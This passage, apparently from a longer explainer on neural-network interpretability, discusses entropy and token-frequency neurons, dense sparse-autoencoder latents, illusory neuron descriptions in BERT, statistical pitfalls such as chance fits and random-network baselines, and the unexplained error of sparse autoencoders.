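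However, forcing a neuron to a chosen value shows only what it can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which a higher activation made the model more confident, and concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. One possible reason, based on the two-number example, is that when the stream already points the other way along the ignored direction, the neuron's output first cancels part of that component and makes the stream shorter.

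Stolfo and colleagues tested the role of normalisation directly. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed on each token, which gives the total effect. They then repeated this while holding the divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the scores. The share of the effect that depends on normalisation is

1 − (direct effect / total effect)

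If replacing a neuron's activation changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, then 80% of the effect depends on the change in the divisor. In GPT-2 Small, the effects with and without the divisor held fixed did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons.

The mechanism accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that differences in design and training may be the reason.

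Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the mechanism by replacing the changing divisor with a fixed number, at one place in the network at a time, while training the model a little more. Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version with fixed divisors.

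With a fixed divisor, a neuron in the last layer can affect the output only through its direct effect on the scores, so this result confirms that the direct effect is negligible. But Baroni and colleagues also gave a control copy of the model the same extra training without changing its normalisation, and the neurons' effect shrank considerably there too. Some of the change therefore comes from the extra training, an effect they attribute to their choice of settings.

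The model with fixed divisors was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. This would happen if neurons that lower confidence had stopped working, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause. The model's loss on held-out text was only 0.025 higher than the control's, so entropy neurons are either not very important for average performance or easy to replace.

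### When entropy neurons fire

An entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence, which is useful when the model would otherwise be overconfident. In the three-word example, halving the scores raises the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability) from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first word is correct, and lowers it from 2.14 to 1.41 if the second is correct. Assuming that one of these two is always correct, halving the scores lowers the average loss whenever the first is correct less than about 74% of the time. The original scores gave the first word a probability of 87%.

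Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the rise in loss.

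Repeated text often makes a model very confident, because the model can copy what came next the first time. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and found that neuron 2378 became much more active during the second copy. When they held its activation down to the average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20%.

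The neuron's activation on repeated text comes partly from attention heads in GPT-2 Small that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict the token that followed it. Disabling the most important of these heads reduced the activation from about 9 to about 4.

So neuron 2378 can be described at least partly by its input, as a neuron that activates when the text has started to repeat itself. This would be easy to miss in a list of top examples, because the repeated passages could be about anything and a short snippet around each activation might leave out the first copy.

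Another neuron, 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Stolfo and colleagues point out that the model should be less certain there. For example, after a text mentions "Mr. Smith", the next "Mr." may be followed by a different name.

### Neurons that shift predictions towards common words

Stolfo and colleagues found a second way for neurons to adjust confidence. When a model cannot predict the next word well, a safe prediction is to give each word a probability equal to its frequency in general text. The neurons, which they call token frequency neurons, move the output towards or away from this default by changing each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

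To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average, but kept the part of the scores that follows word frequency unchanged. For some neurons in Pythia 410M, replacing the activation then had much less effect on the loss. These neurons change the scores directly, so the mechanism doesn't depend on normalisation.

One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer, brings the output closer to the general frequencies of words by lowering the scores of common words and raising those of rare ones. According to Stolfo and colleagues, this works because the model on average predicts common words even more often than they occur. Someone who read only a list of the words whose scores this neuron raises might see many unrelated words and miss that the relevant property is their rarity.

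Gurnee and colleagues also describe neurons that effectively switch off attention heads. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens, and the first token usually contributes very little to its output, so a head that directs most of its attention there adds almost nothing. When the researchers removed one such neuron's contribution to a head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. Like entropy neurons, these neurons are easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them.

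### Latents that are active on a tenth of all tokens

Training a sparse autoencoder favours latents that are rarely active, yet some latents fire very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

Researchers first judged dense latents cautiously. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), at Google DeepMind, wrote that such latents "often seem uninterpretable", and the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls them "seemingly uninterpretable". Sun and colleagues describe them as hard to interpret from their activations alone. Researchers also suspected that they were artefacts of autoencoder training and did not reflect anything in the language model.

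This suspicion was plausible because a common penalty counts how many latents are active on each token. The penalty is the same for one latent that fires on 20% of tokens as for 20 latents that each fire on 1%, so it doesn't steer training away from the dense one if that latent helps with reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This largely eliminated the dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

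They then scored how well automated descriptions fitted the latents, giving more weight to latents that fire often. The scores stayed about the same or improved, but the team was unsure whether the new penalty was better overall. A reader of their post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected that dense latents might represent something in the model that is active most of the time. Splitting them up could then raise interpretability scores while making the autoencoder a less accurate account of the model.

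### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or the autoencoder. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and identified the directions of its dense latents. They deleted everything along these directions from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

The new autoencoder should have about as many dense latents as the first if the training method produces them regardless of the data, but few if they reflect something in the deleted directions. As a control, the researchers trained a third autoencoder after deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents. They ran the experiment with autoencoders of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

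At both sizes, the autoencoder trained without the dense directions learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. Training the original autoencoders for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents. These results are good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but they don't show that those directions mean anything or that each dense latent corresponds to one feature.

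Sun and colleagues also found that many dense latents come in pairs. They gave latent i a score based on its encoder weights eᵢ, which determine when it fires, and its direction dᵢ:

score(i) = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

A score near 1 means another latent is almost exactly opposite in both respects. (Two nearly identical latents would also score near 1, but the researchers found none.) Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The two latents in a pair are therefore much like the two poles of a gated neuron, and studying only one shows half of what the direction represents.

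*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace that the dense latents span is stable across random seeds, but the individual latents are not. Sun and colleagues say this is probably because dense latents are often active at the same time, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations equally well from mixtures of the model's features. For example, one latent might combine position in the sentence with position in the paragraph, and so have no simple description.

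### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues then sorted dense latents throughout Gemma 2 2B into six types, using an automatic test for each.

| Type | What the latents represent or do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | which of two ideas in the current text is active | more than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way |
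| Null-space | directions that the output layer nearly ignores | more than 0.2 of the encoder weights' length lies in the ten weakest directions |
| Alphabet | scores of next tokens that begin with a certain letter | at least 90 of the 100 tokens raised or lowered most share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
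| Principal-component | the direction along which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Alphabet latents are the clearest example of units that can be explained only by their effect on the output. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The text that activates it need not contain an R, because the latent relates to the model's prediction of the next token. About a fifth of the dense latents in layer 25 (21 of them) were alphabet latents.

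Null-space latents connect dense latents to entropy neurons. Sun and colleagues found them hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and the tokens they promote are mostly odd ones that were rare in the model's training data. But removing the direction of one of these latents, number 14325, changed the model's output entropy far more than removing random latents did. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the divisor in the final normalisation, as expected if the direction works like an entropy neuron.

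About 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 are null-space latents, but these may not all regulate confidence. The test measures only the direction of their weights, and removing some of them had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents track other internal signals.

Context-binding latents are hard to interpret because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the two fired on healthcare and a press conference. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The second model found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71% when they came from other texts.

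A fixed topic therefore can't describe this pair of latents. The description "whichever of the two main ideas is currently active" might fit, much as "mine" described discs in Othello-GPT better than "black" did. But Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to put into words.

The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents. Some types in the table are only partly explained, since the researchers say principal-component latents are generally not easy to interpret. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features. They studied mainly one model. The title's claim that dense latents are features is well supported for some types, but not for dense latents in general.

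Frequent latents have also been hard to interpret in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency band was "crisply interpretable". In the study's main test, a judge sees four inputs that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. A latent that activates on very different inputs but has a consistent effect on the output would fail this test, so the result doesn't show whether the frequent latents could be explained by their effects.

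### Measuring the effect on the output

The usual way to estimate a component's effect on the output would also have missed entropy neurons. It multiplies the component's output by the output layer's weights and treats the normalisation divisor as fixed. Entropy neurons act mostly by changing that divisor, so they appear to do almost nothing. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small and found that the average error was about half the size of the average effect.

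A description such as "lowers the model's confidence" would also score badly on the 2023 simulation test, because it doesn't specify which tokens activate the neuron. Yet it correctly predicts that the neuron will flatten the output probabilities and leave the ranking of words nearly unchanged. To find that description, researchers had to change the neuron's activation and let the normalisation change in response.

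## Explanations that come too easily: random networks and unstable readings

In most of the cases so far, researchers missed a good description of a unit. They can also make the opposite mistake and accept an unwarranted one.

### One neuron, three readings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about what songs meant. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat. The sentences from each collection suggested a clear description of the neuron, but those from the other two contradicted it.

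To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. They didn't know which sets contained top examples and which were random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
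| at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The "neurons" here are the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence. No function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, so there is little reason to expect a single number to mean more than a random direction. The table therefore doesn't show that neurons inside a layer are no better than random directions. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines for that question in a newer model.

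Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's vectors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences within a region have similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. In another collection, the ten furthest sentences would have something else in common.

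Some patterns probably came from the annotators. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

However, for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the activation rose. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in a single collection about 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. BERT's vectors do contain stable directions, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

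Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its top examples from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and reports that each set of examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next token, which should behave more consistently across subjects. The paper acknowledges that a neuron's top examples could still be misleading if the neuron fires most strongly in only one kind of text.

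The three patterns show that all three of the obvious descriptions of neuron 221 were wrong or incomplete. The neuron could still have a single description, as may be true of the neuron that responded to cats and cars, which Cammarata now reads as a V-shape detector.

### The odds of a lucky fit

A description can also fit a few examples by luck. Suppose a loose description such as "pointed" suits a share q of all images. If it has nothing to do with the neuron, it suits all nine of the neuron's top examples with probability q⁹, provided the examples are independent. If someone tries m unrelated descriptions, the probability that at least one suits all nine is

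1 − (1 − q⁹)ᵐ

| Share of all images the description suits | One description tried | 1,000 descriptions tried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00002 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | almost 100% |

A person glancing over a grid of pictures may reject many descriptions without noticing, and a language model can produce thousands on request. The specificity of the descriptions also matters greatly. Trying a thousand descriptions that each fit 30% of pictures is less likely to produce a match by chance than trying twenty that each fit 70%.

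In real searches, many descriptions overlap, as "pointed" and "tapering" do, so a thousand of them amount to fewer independent tries than this calculation assumes. But top examples are often alike, which makes a chance fit more likely. If the nine images are three groups of near-duplicates, a description with a base rate of 0.3 fits with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and a thousand tries are almost certain to produce a fit.

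The same problem arises when someone keeps one description fixed and searches many units for a match. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in an autoencoder with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. In one test, they picked the most promising latent for each concept and measured how well it detected that concept. At one setting, an autoencoder whose directions stayed fixed at random values scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one.

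Neuroscientists met this problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model with random weights. It compares many measurements of the network's activity with whether 300 sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, and some of the measurements pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

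A standard statistical correction works for this example because the number of comparisons is known. Correcting for verbal descriptions is much harder because nobody counts how many a person considered.

### Predicting fresh inputs

If a researcher settles on one description and then tests it on new images, the number of descriptions rejected earlier doesn't matter, because the new images played no part in the choice. For example, the researcher could use the description to predict a neuron's response to 20 new images, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. An unrelated description with a base rate of 0.5 would be right about each image half the time, and about all 20 roughly once in a million tries.

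Testing a neuron's description requires images that don't activate the neuron, because top examples alone can't distinguish "animal" from "pet" for a neuron that fires only for pets. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels to correct descriptions, the score based only on top examples never fell.

Adding random inputs to the top examples still leaves many wrong labels undetected. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a common compromise, a sample of half top examples and half random inputs. When they added wrong labels, the correlation between description and activation fell for only 60% of units with this sample, compared with almost 100% when they sampled all the inputs at random. The OpenAI and Anthropic teams used mixed samples of this kind in their 2023 tests, so their scores for broad descriptions may have been too high.

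Suppose pets appear in 0.1% of inputs and other animals in another 0.1%. A sample of 25 random inputs will include one of the other animals about 2.5% of the time. In the other samples, the explanations "pet" and "animal" make identical predictions.

Near misses, such as a wolf or a wild rabbit, would distinguish between the two descriptions, and a researcher can choose or create them on purpose. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated inputs favour descriptions that are too narrow, so a good test also needs a sample of the inputs that make the unit fire.

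New inputs also need to come from more than one source. A description of neuron 221 based on songs might predict its strongest responses to unseen Quora questions quite well but fail on text from novels.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

A description can pass all these tests and still mislead a researcher about what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights and found latents that were about as easy to describe as those from trained networks.

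They compared five versions of each Pythia language model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for each token before any other calculation.

| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | from before training | from before training |
| Randomised, with embeddings | random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights | random in the same way |
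| Randomised, without embeddings | random, with the mean and spread of the trained weights | trained |
| Control | trained | new random numbers every time a token appears |

The researchers took 100 latents from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a description of each latent from the examples that activated it most. The model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

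In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. By common measures, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores did separate trained from random single-layer networks.

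The scores also depended little on the quality of the autoencoder. In the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues tried a much smaller autoencoder that could use only four latents at a time instead of 32. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its latents scored about the same.

Examples of the latents help explain these results. In the network as it was before training, one latent activates on the word "papers" in all its top examples, whether the text is about essays, sandpaper or vehicle documents. In a network with random weights and embeddings, another activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company's name and in "Tony Stark". The language model described this latent as responding to nouns for people or things with authority, and missed the obvious pattern that the examples all contain "Stark". In the trained network, by contrast, one latent responds to phrases about economic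 development.

The explanation "fires on the word 'papers'" would probably predict the latent's activations on fresh text well, and the latent is interpretable by the definition based on vocabulary, length and accuracy. But this doesn't show that the network learned anything about papers. Even a random network gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector, and enough of that vector survives the later layers for an autoencoder to find it. The control has trained weights but no consistent starting vectors, and its latents score near chance. Consistent starting vectors therefore seem to matter more for this score than training does.

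Heap and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the embeddings are already in superposition, and random networks preserve it. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few active features z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The features have new directions, but there are as many as before and they are just as rarely active, so researchers can still use an autoencoder to look for them.

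The other proposed cause is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. The researchers tested artificial data with and without sparse features. Autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to describe the data with sparse features. The difference was much smaller after the data had passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network had produced sparse-looking structure. The researchers leave open which cause matters more in transformers.

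One measurement did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the share pᵢ of each latent's total activation that fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

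High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the control had the highest entropy. Only the trained networks had a group of latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to fit.

Interventions should also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues could make their trained model write in Arabic script by manipulating its Arabic latent, but no change to a "papers" latent can make a network with random weights write about papers.

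*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. If a trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised copies of itself, the probability of this happening by luck is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. Comparisons with partly trained copies can show when in training a feature appeared. Such tests are easier to run in interpretability than in other sciences. For example, neuroscientists can't make a copy of a brain with random connections.

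### A unit that is really opaque

The latents in Heap and colleagues' control are nearly opaque by design. They respond to random numbers that the researchers drew anew for each token, and the text contains no trace of those numbers. The language model still wrote a description of every latent, including one that began "Function words and occasionally nouns or proper nouns". These descriptions scored near chance, which shows that the test can reject descriptions of this kind.

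A unit can also be opaque when its output depends only on its input. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a message into 256 bits, which people use to check whether the message has changed. The US standards agency NIST sets out every step of the calculation in its *Secure Hash Standard* (2012). We can treat the first of the 256 bits as a neuron that fires when the bit is 1.

The bit fires for the messages "a", "g" and "h" but not for "b" through "f", so someone who tested only the first six letters might wrongly call it an "a" detector. In longer messages too, changing one letter flips the bit about half the time. No published description based on a message's letters, length or subject predicts the bit noticeably better than chance, although nobody has proved that no such description exists.

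If the vocabulary V contains only words about the content of messages, the first bit of a message's SHA-256 hash appears opaque at any useful accuracy τ. If V includes the additions, shifts and logical operations in the SHA-256 standard, a few pages describe the bit perfectly. If V includes the name of the function, "the first bit of SHA-256" is enough. The name refers to a procedure that anyone can apply to a new message, so using it is different from coining a word for whatever activates a unit.

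Even a complete description of the procedure doesn't let anyone predict the bit without carrying it out. Someone can therefore know how a unit works without knowing which inputs activate it. Entropy neurons are a milder case. Many of them are hard to describe by subject but easy to describe by their effect on the model's confidence. A network might also contain a unit that counts the steps of some internal calculation. Someone looking at the text that activates it would find the unit meaningless unless they understood the calculation.

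A language model is unlikely to learn anything as scrambled as SHA-256 from ordinary text, because training favours units that improve predictions, and a unit unrelated to anything in the text wouldn't. Some units could still be faulty, half-trained or tied to an internal calculation nobody has worked out. The 2 to 4% of poles that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand could include some of these, or they could all have simple descriptions that nobody has proposed.

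### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct a network's activations perfectly, and the part they miss is another place to look for opaque activity. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of this error, x − x̂, they could predict by multiplying the original activations x by a fixed matrix. For example, suppose an autoencoder has learned every feature in a layer except sarcasm, which has its own direction. The error is then roughly the sarcasm part of x, which a matrix can pick out. An error that a matrix can predict may therefore consist of ordinary features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet.

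Across autoencoders for several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A similar method predicted most of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore not just noise, and much of it could be features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, larger autoencoders reduced the predictable part of the error, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was held constant. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variation by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

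*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found a similar division with autoencoders trained only on medical text. They left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, but less of it was predictable. This makes sense if training on one subject lets an autoencoder learn more of the missing features without reducing the rest of the error.

The unpredictable part of the error affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The network therefore uses something that autoencoders of this design don't learn, even as they get larger.

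Autoencoders describe activations as sums of a few fixed directions. The activity they miss may still have a simple description in another form, as the Othello board did. Some of the error may also come from the autoencoder itself, and outputs from autoencoders on earlier parts of the network could predict a little of the error.

Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and automated descriptions of its latents scored about five percentage points lower. The gap suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features. But since descriptions can fit the latents of random networks too, even a good score would be weak evidence that the new latents are features the network learned.
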